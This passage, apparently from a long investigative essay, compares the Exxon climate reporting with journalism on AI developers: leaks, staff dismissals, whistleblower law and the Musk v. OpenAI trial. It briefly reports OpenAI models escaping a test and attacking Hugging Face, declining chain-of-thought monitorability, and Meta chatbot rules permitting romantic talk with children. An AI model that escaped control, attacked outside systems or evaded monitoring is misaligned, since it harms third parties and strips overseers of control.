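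Coll replied for the journalism school. He said that it named its funders publicly and that they had no control over the reporting.

ExxonMobil's complaint about the money looks stronger now than it did then. In January 2016, three months after the first Columbia article, campaigners and lawyers met at the Family Fund's New York office to discuss how to hold Exxon accountable, according to *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked* (Beaumont, 2026). The *Defence Skeleton Argument* also says that public records released in 2023 show the fund worked with activists to push New York's attorney general into acting. It relies on a brief from an advocacy group that opposes the climate cases, so this claim needs some caution. Still, a charity that pays for an investigation of a company and then helps to organise a campaign against it is not a neutral funder, and readers of the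 first article would have wanted to know.

The school's strongest defence is that the evidence came from Exxon's own papers, including the record of what Duane LeVine told the board in 1989. The company could check the quotations against the originals, and a donor could not change what those originals said.

A donor can affect which companies reporters investigate and how long they can afford to look. That is a good reason to disclose the grants and to check the articles against the documents. But nobody has produced evidence that a Rockefeller charity altered a sentence in either series.

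### The hacking of Exxon's critics

Kert Davies, who founded the Climate Investigations Center, was at the January 2016 meeting. About a month later he began to receive phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to trick people into giving away access to their accounts. He received more than 80. Some looked like notifications from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, and he clicked on some of the links. Another appeared to come from a colleague and offered a file called "ExxonMobil (confidential).docx".

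The Justice Department eventually confirmed that hackers had broken into the accounts of more than 100 victims, including a group of Exxon's critics, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *US Trial Could Reveal Who Paid Hackers To Target Exxon Climate Critics* (2026). The known targets among Exxon's critics were mainly campaigners, lawyers and funders, not the reporters who wrote the 2015 stories.

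One man has been convicted, an Israeli private investigator named Aviram Azari. He had hired hackers to target American climate activists, African officials, and critics of the German company Wirecard. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud, and aggravated identity theft, and in late 2023 a New York judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison (*Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

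At the sentencing, Peter Frumhoff, a victim who teaches at Harvard, said he had found himself whispering in his own home and described a "chilling effect on our work" (Fortune, 2023). He hoped prosecutors would go on to expose who had paid Azari, which the guilty plea had not revealed.

Prosecutors have since offered an answer but have not yet proved it. They accuse another Israeli private investigator, Amit Forlit, of conspiracy to commit computer hacking, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and wire fraud. *Private eye accused of hacking American climate activists loses UK extradition fight* (Copley and Newlove, 2025) describes the scheme alleged in a prosecutor's affidavit. According to the affidavit, a Washington, D.C., lobbying firm working for a Texas oil company picked out people it wanted to discredit. Forlit or an accomplice passed lists of targets to Azari, whose hackers went after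 them. The firm then shared with the oil company private documents that were "likely obtained through the successful hacking". Soon afterwards the documents appeared in news articles meant to undermine the state investigations, and the oil company cited those articles in court.

Prosecutors say the lobbying firm paid Forlit $16 million between 2013 and 2018, according to DeSmog's *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire’s Extradition to U.S* (2026).

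The indictment names neither ExxonMobil nor DCI Group, which lobbied for ExxonMobil for many years. E&E News' *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time* reports that US government papers instead refer to a "D.C. lobbying firm" and to one of the world's largest oil and gas corporations, based in Irving, Texas, where ExxonMobil then had its headquarters. But one passage of the affidavit, apparently by oversight, says that employees of "DCI Group" shared versions of a memo stolen from an environmental lawyer.

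Some coverage goes further than the court papers. Inner City Press' *Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon Has Motions Due July 13* says that Forlit's own lawyers "have said he hacked for Exxon". In the passage that names the companies, the *Defence Skeleton Argument* says only that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group", a firm representing ExxonMobil. The lawyers were describing the accusation to argue that it was political.

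Forlit, ExxonMobil and DCI all deny the hacking allegations. In a deposition made public in 2022, Forlit said he had "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking". ExxonMobil told NPR that it had not been involved in or aware of any hacking, and would condemn it "in the strongest possible terms". A DCI executive, Craig Stevens, called the allegations "false and unsubstantiated" and said that US officials had not questioned anybody at the firm. In Azari's case, prosecutors did not accuse ExxonMobil or DCI of wrongdoing. They wrote that ExxonMobil had used news stories based on stolen material in its defence, which its lawyers could have done without knowing how the newspapers got the material.

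British police arrested Forlit at Heathrow Airport in April 2024. He fought extradition, arguing in part that American prosecutors were using him to pursue ExxonMobil on behalf of Democrats. That argument became harder to believe when the Trump administration, which has tried to block climate lawsuits, kept pressing for his extradition and won it. The High Court in London refused him permission to appeal on 19 March 2026. In early April he pleaded not guilty in New York and was released on a $1 million bond (Clark, 2026, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*). By mid-October he was wearing an ankle monitor and still awaiting trial, according to a New York Times report excerpted in SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

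The trial may reveal who paid for the hacking, which the victims have been unable to prove for a decade. But a jury could convict Forlit without deciding whether anyone at ExxonMobil knew about it.

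## AI developers: leaks and former employees

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Reporters who investigate them without the legal power to demand evidence need internal documents and people willing to talk, as the Exxon reporters did, but they often get both much sooner. The Exxon stories covered events up to 38 years old, while some of the best recent stories about OpenAI describe employee emails sent only months earlier. But many of the people who could explain those emails still work for OpenAI, own shares in it or have signed a promise to keep quiet.

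### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, just after several prominent people had left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported on the agreement that the company asked departing employees to sign. Piper had seen the agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company, known as a non-disparagement agreement. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), Piper reported that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

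Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the main point within days. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. The claim that OpenAI never took back equity is a weak defence, because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out.

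Piper tested the second half in a follow-up story, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts. She found Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. In two cases she reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to sign. The signature doesn't prove Altman had read the relevant clause, since chief executives sign many papers without studying them. But it ties him to the policy more directly than any evidence from the 2015 reporting ties Exxon's chief executive to the decision to stress doubt.

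OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from one-sided non-disparagement terms. Some observers doubted that every former employee had been notified. Piper was confident that most had, but outsiders could not easily check, because anyone still bound by the original terms was forbidden to say so.

The story was unusually successful. It started from a document that OpenAI admitted was real, and the policy changed within weeks. It also changed how to read earlier reporting on the company, because a former employee's silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

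### Meta's rules for chatbots

Reuters obtained an even better document in August 2025, Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots could say. According to the Reuters story, as republished by Global News, the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, give false medical information, and help someone make the racist argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, so readers didn't have to trust whoever supplied it.

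Reporters on the Exxon story never found out who approved the company's public line, but reporters on the Meta story learned that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, along with its chief ethicist. The approvers may not all have read every example, but their number makes it hard to blame one careless employee. According to Senator Markey's office, Meta later called the passage about children an error, which would mean that several departments had missed it.

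Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children from its rules after Reuters sent it questions, but before the story ran. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, put the change slightly later, writing to Meta that it had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. The difference is small but useful to other reporters, because a request for comment was enough to change the policy.

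The document had the same limit as the Exxon papers. It set rules for what a chatbot could say, but it didn't show what chatbots had said to children or how often. Meta holds the chat logs that could show this.

### What insiders gave reporters about OpenAI

Two works from 2025 gathered much more material on OpenAI than a news story can hold. For her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao drew on internal correspondence and interviews with about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. The *OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups put online that June, mostly collects news reports, public statements and court papers that were already available. Like the Center for Climate Integrity's list of oil industry documents, it helps readers compare what a company said at different times but adds little new evidence.

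In April 2026 the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It relied heavily on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Such distrust had already led the board to remove Altman in 2023, though he returned within days.

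Henry Shaw and Roger Cohen wrote their Exxon papers as part of their jobs, with no idea that anyone would use them against the company. Sutskever and Amodei wrote their memos to build a case against Altman, and each went on to found a competing company. The memos are good evidence of what senior colleagues believed about Altman, but each alleged deception needs its own proof. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a legal podcast episode about the article, ends with the question of whether any of the legal problems the article raised would be enough to change OpenAI's course.

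The New York Times used more ordinary documents for its story of 29 September, available as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Times reporters saw messages in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the company could release the models on time. Months later, in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

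Banerjee looked for an exchange much like this one, in which a warning reached the people in charge and they replied, but couldn't find one. The headline's suggestion that executives ignored the warning is a little unfair, since they read it and decided that speed mattered more. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously and without permission. The messages also don't show that better monitoring would have stopped the July attack.

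The Times also drew on independent security researchers, a kind of source the Exxon reporters lacked. The researchers said they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports. A shorter version of the story in The Straits Times (2026) adds that OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. Such researchers can confirm that security flaws existed, but a reporter who used one to read the company's messages would risk prosecution and would be doing what hackers did to Exxon's critics.

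On 4 November, Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five unnamed people (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, two widely used workplace services.

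Five sources are better than one, but readers can't tell whether the five worked on different teams or had all heard the same complaint. People willing to be named have supported some of what they said. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Federal agents had also arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had used an employee AI tool to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that the worry about insiders was justified, but it won't confirm everything the five sources said.

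OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In August, before the Reuters story appeared, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one source. The story can't have prompted that move, and the July attack is a more likely cause.

### Resignations as evidence

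Some insiders have published their own warnings instead of going to a reporter. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after working for three years, there and at OpenAI, on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His resignation letter on X drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers called for new rules after he spoke publicly about the technology escaping human control. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying that Congress should "act with urgency".

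The News International credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate onto the same bill, which it says a decade of hearings had failed to do. That is probably too much credit, because lawmakers had spent the summer reading about the attack on Hugging Face, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. Still, few leaked documents have had an effect in Washington so quickly.

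A warning like this is good evidence of what the researcher believes, and a researcher who has trained such models is worth listening to. But it doesn't establish what the company's executives knew or decided. Werthamer's opinion of Exxon's later leaders had the same limit, since he had left before they settled on their public position.

People also leave for different reasons, and headlines tend to group them together. KFGO, a radio station, listed three "alarm bells" from OpenAI employees in a single week in February 2026. One researcher had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought might be used to manipulate users. An engineer had posted on X about feeling an "existential threat" from AI and alluded to lost jobs. OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called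 "absolutely false".

### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack.

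OpenAI said on 9 October that it had "parted ways" with the three after an investigation found that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It didn't say what the violations were, and didn't link the firings to METR or the attack.

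The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had given their account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to three groups that oversee safety at the company. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and each described what had happened in his or her own case.

- Korbak said the company told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
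- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She said she had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He had shared material outside OpenAI after removing sensitive details, and the letter says he kept his managers informed and discussed the work with directors and senior executives. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

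The three gave specific accounts under their own names, which OpenAI could contradict in detail if they were false, while OpenAI has named only a type of offence. The three's version is therefore easier to test, but not necessarily right. They have reputations to protect, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. Balesni's explanation of the motive is an inference, since the letter cites no message or conversation in which a manager gave that reason.

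Both sides may also be partly right. The letter says that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that the three had followed the norms at the time. OpenAI could have found real breaches of its written rules by people who reasonably thought they were following its practice. Settling the matter would require the dated policies, the messages to METR, and whatever managers wrote to each other before the dismissals. A lawyer in an employment lawsuit could demand these, but a reporter can't.

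Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said they had not told the media about their own dismissal either. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said that nobody at the company had raised it with them.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relied on The Information. Aschenbrenner gave a different account, which the blogger thezvi retells in *OpenAI #8*. He said he sent the board a memo about security after a serious security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for it. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather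 than warning him again.

The Reuters story makes his concern look less unusual, since five people described similar warnings to leaders and the board, but it doesn't establish why he lost his job.

Neither side has said that any of the three researchers was fired for talking to a reporter. But the dismissals may still make reporting harder. Wang warned those who remained that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Employees who can't tell whether it's safe to call an approved evaluator will be even more careful about calling a newspaper.

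### What the law protects

A few weeks after Vox's story in 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both might help a worried employee reach the board, but neither gives the public any information, and the committee included many of the company's own directors. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to this committee and two other groups after losing their jobs.

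California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, partly addresses the employees' argument. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if no other rule has been broken, or who report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself. Developers may not punish these employees or use contracts to silence them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who makes a report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

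The protection is narrow in three ways that matter to reporters. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably most engineers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. And the protection applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, so it does not cover employees who go to a newspaper.

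SB 53 would have done little to protect most of the sources in the cases above. Whoever gave Reuters the Meta rules would probably have had no protection, because a chatbot flirting with a child, though a serious harm, doesn't injure 50 people at once. The two employees in the Times story might have been protected for emailing executives, if the danger was large enough, but not for showing the emails to reporters. The law also doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tells METR more than the company allows, because METR isn't a government authority.

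Federal law has similar gaps. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The federal trade secrets law protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Neither protection covers giving a document to a journalist. Congress had still not passed a federal AI safety law when Coxon's letter revived the push for one in September 2026.

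European rules give more protection to workers who go to the press. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects them in some circumstances, such as when an official report has produced no proper response in time or the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of that act. But most of the people in the OpenAI stories worked for an American company in California, so the directive is unlikely to help them.

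Reporters have better protection, because California's constitution prevents courts from holding them in contempt for refusing to name a source. This does little to protect an employee whose company can search its own systems to see who opened a file.

### How the conditions differ from Exxon's

| | Exxon, 2015 | AI developers, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the events | About 26 to 38 years for the main papers | Often months, sometimes a few years |
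| Main witnesses | Retired or former scientists, mostly named | Current and former staff, often unnamed |
| What a witness could lose | Little that is known | A job, future work in a small industry, sometimes valuable equity |
| Internal records | Paper copies, and two archives the companies had donated | Emails, chat messages and shared code, with no known donated archive |
| Can readers check the documents? | Largely, because InsideClimate News posted the main ones | Less often, because reporters may see messages without publishing them |

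The largest advantage of reporting on AI developers now is being early. Many of Banerjee's potential witnesses had died or developed dementia, while almost everyone involved in OpenAI's decisions is still alive to be questioned. Early reporting can also change what a company does next, as Vox's story did, whereas reporting in 2015 came too late to change what Exxon told the public in 1989.

But early reporters don't know how things will turn out. Supran and colleagues could score Exxon's forecasts against four decades of temperature records. Nobody can yet score Coxon's warning about AI escaping human control in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face shows that some of the danger is real, but not how great it is.

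Anonymous sources are also harder for readers to assess. InsideClimate News could name Ed Garvey, so readers could consider his old job and compare his memory with letters from the time. When five unnamed people describe OpenAI's security, readers have to rely on the news organisation's judgement of who they are and what they want. Sources may want to protect the value of shares they own, or to damage it if they have left for a rival. Reporters can allow for these motives but can't explain them to readers without giving their sources away.

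Reporters also need technical help to judge the evidence. OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared code doesn't include the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. That is a good answer to the fear that a spy could copy a finished model, but a weaker one to the fear that a rival could learn how OpenAI builds its models, because code and research notes may reveal the method without the weights. A reporter who didn't know the difference might think OpenAI had rebutted the whole story.

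The dispute over the Astra model is harder still. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues refer to "supposed" new designs that would make such checks harder, so they don't confirm The Information's article. But the letter mentions "the drop in CoT monitorability in Astra-class models" as a fact when describing Korbak's work. It therefore confirms that the checks had become less effective, but not whether a new design was the cause. A reporter covering AI needs the kind of help that climate scientists gave InsideClimate News, but many of the people best able to give it work for the developers or depend on them for access.

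Records may be the biggest difference from the Exxon case. Exxon's papers survived because people kept copies and the company gave boxes of them to a university. At OpenAI, wide internal access worried some employees, but it also meant that many people could see a document and decide that outsiders ought to know about it. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. It has good reasons to, because rival governments would pay a lot for the technology, but the restrictions also leave fewer people who could notice a problem and make it easier to trace anyone who reports one.

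Companies can also set messages to delete automatically. Google, which also develops AI models, for years let many employee chats disappear after 24 hours, and a federal judge found in 2023 that it had failed to preserve chats it was required to keep for a lawsuit. With settings like these, an AI researcher may have no messages left after a day, whereas an Exxon scientist could find a memo in the attic forty years later. Companies must stop such deletions once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a reporter's questions don't by themselves create that duty.

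## AI developers: court records and official demands

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of lying. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but the memo still ended up in a court file. Elon Musk's lawyers showed him the memo two years later and questioned him about it under oath.

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The lawsuit, *Musk v. OpenAI*, produced a lot of evidence about the board's removal of Altman in November 2023. Reporters had already spent well over a year on the same events, so their findings can be compared with the court evidence.

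### What reporters had found by March 2025

When the board fired Altman, it told the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave an account in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The fullest account came on 28 March 2025, when The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. She had interviewed dozens of insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

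The blogger thezvi lists her main findings in *OpenAI #12*. Altman had told the board that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He hadn't told the directors that ChatGPT was about to come out, or that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He had also told Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to leave the board, which McCauley had never said.

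Hagey also reported that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, largely backed by screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

The Exxon reporters never learned this much about what happened in a boardroom, but Hagey was writing about recent events, and many of the people involved were willing to talk.

### What the lawsuit confirmed, corrected and revealed

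Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, six months after Hagey's article. Sutskever's lawyer designated the testimony highly confidential, but part of it later became public. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows lawyers asking him about individual sentences in her article.

| Subject | What reporters had published | What the lawsuit added |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence against Altman | March 2025: Sutskever collected it, largely from Murati's screenshots | October 2025: confirmed. The independent directors had asked him for it |
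| Sutskever's plans | March 2025: he was waiting for a board that would replace Altman | October 2025: confirmed. He had considered it for at least a year |
| The staff's reaction | March 2025: he had expected employees to cheer | October 2025: corrected. He had not expected strong feelings either way |
| Merger talks with Anthropic | November 2023: OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic's chief executive | October 2025: confirmed that talks took place, with a participant's account of a call |
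| Murati's complaints | March 2025: she had brought the board many complaints about Altman | May 2026: largely confirmed in her own recorded testimony |
| Brockman's journal | Nothing | January 2026: revealed |

Hagey's reporting held up well. Sutskever identified only one error, which concerned his own expectations, and he told the lawyers he had never spoken to her.

The deposition was most useful for showing how little Sutskever had checked. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, again on Murati's word and without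 asking Brockman.

One of the memo's safety allegations had the same weakness. Hagey reported that Altman told Murati the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review the GPT-4 Turbo model, and that the head lawyer denied it. The memo has a section on this episode, but Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

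Murati supplied most of the material in Sutskever's memo, so the memo and the news stories that drew on it are less independent than they look. That does not clear Altman, because Sutskever passed on screenshots as well as gossip, and he stood by his view that Altman had lied to him about how the company would be run.

Murati's testimony therefore matters more than the memo. In a video deposition played at the trial in May 2026, she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She testified under penalty of perjury, as Harrison Dupré points out. The trial also showed how quickly she had changed sides. An unofficial copy of a Verge report on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026) describes 78 text messages between her and Altman over 14 hours, starting two days after the firing.

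Toner also testified by video. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the court there was "no single cause" for the firing but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her testimony closely matches what she and Hagey had already told the public, so it adds few facts, though it is more credible because she gave it under oath.

News reports can also garble testimony. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) says he told the jury on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. Bloomberg reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Bloomberg's version fits Sutskever's deposition better, where he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them.

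The lawyers also asked about Sutskever's financial interests, which readers seldom learn when a source is anonymous. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, its value had risen since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His lawyer would not let him say how much the stake was worth.

His account of the Anthropic talks needs more caution. He remembered a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, about a merger in which they would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. This is one participant's memory after almost two years. OpenAI's lawyer also had a reason to ask about the talks, because they make the directors look friendly to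 a rival.

### A memo nobody requested and a journal nobody knew about

Sutskever had written a second memo, criticising Brockman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) describes about seventy pages of memos, while the document about Altman runs to 52. The second memo may explain the difference. Musk's lawyers still did not have it on the day of the deposition. Sutskever's lawyer told them that they had never requested it, although public reporting had mentioned it. They disputed this and said they would go to the judge. If she was right, they could have learned from news reports what to request.

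The lawsuit's main revelation was Brockman's journal. Nobody outside the case knew it existed until January 2026, when Musk's lawyers disclosed that they had hundreds of pages of it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. A reporter would have had almost no chance of getting it, because a private journal isn't sent to colleagues who might leak it.

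Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted Brockman's journal when she refused to decide the case for OpenAI before trial. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, she thought the entries could be read in different ways, one of which supported Musk's claim of fraud. The jury heard about the journal on 4 May. A few days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman had asked himself, "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026).

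OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had cherry-picked the entries, and ExxonMobil made a similar complaint about the reporters in 2015. The complaint is easier to address in court, where a company's lawyers can show the jury the surrounding pages and ask the writer what he meant.

The public also learned of an exchange that the jury did not see. Two days before jury selection, Musk contacted Brockman about settling. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". The judge excluded the exchange because it was part of settlement talks, according to The Next Web.

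### A verdict about timing

Musk wanted the court to send up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company, as Ruwitch (2026) reported. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

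Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* makes clear that the jurors never decided whether OpenAI's founders had broken a promise. They weren't asked whether the board had been right to fire Altman. The testimony about his honesty is on the public record, but no court has ruled on it.

The lawsuit also revealed little about how dangerous OpenAI's models are, because discovery is limited by the legal claims, whatever else the public wants to know. Musk was keen to tell the jury that AI might kill everyone, judging by a headline from SFist (2026), but his claims concerned a charity's money. The safety reviews came up because they were among the reasons for firing Altman, and a magistrate judge had ruled that the firing was relevant. Sutskever's lawyer objected repeatedly when the questions went further.

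### How Meta and Anthropic got their books

The authors who sued AI developers over copyright had a narrower question. They wanted to know how the companies had obtained the books used to train their models, and they got a good answer through discovery.

Some of Meta's training sources were already public. In February 2023 Meta's research paper on its LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. That August the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that he had identified more than 170,000 of the titles.

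Authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta in 2023. Discovery in the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, revealed who had approved the use of another source, LibGen, a much larger pirate library. Filings unsealed in January 2025 included an internal memo recording that Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen after staff had taken the matter to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. One engineer had written that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right.

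Meta had asked to keep some of this material secret. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, finding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. Meta's internal messages became public even though it won on the main question of training in June 2025. Chhabria ruled for the company largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

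*Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in 2024, revealed much more copying than the public evidence had. Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Fewer than 200,000 came from Books3, and the rest came from LibGen and a similar library. The company later bought millions of dollars' worth of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

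Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement cancelled a trial planned for December, at which the authors' lawyers could have questioned executives in public about who approved the downloads and why. More filings still became public in January 2026, including planning papers that showed the company had wanted to keep the scanning project quiet.

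Neither case covered the companies' safety testing. Authors have no legal claim based on a model's dangers, so their lawyers had no grounds to ask about them.

### Cases that could reach safety records

The claims in newer cases concern harm to users, misleading statements about safety, or the dangers of testing itself, so the plaintiffs' lawyers can argue that testing records and internal warnings are relevant.

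| Case or investigation | Stage in early December 2026 | Internal safety records made public |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits over deaths and other harm to users | Dozens filed against OpenAI; some against another company settled | None known from OpenAI's files |
| Subpoena from 42 states, June 2026 | Investigation | None known |
| Suits by Florida (June) and eight other states (October) | Complaints filed | None known |
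| California's suit, 16 November | Complaint filed after an investigation | A count of incidents, but no underlying records known |
| Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas and demands for testimony | None known |

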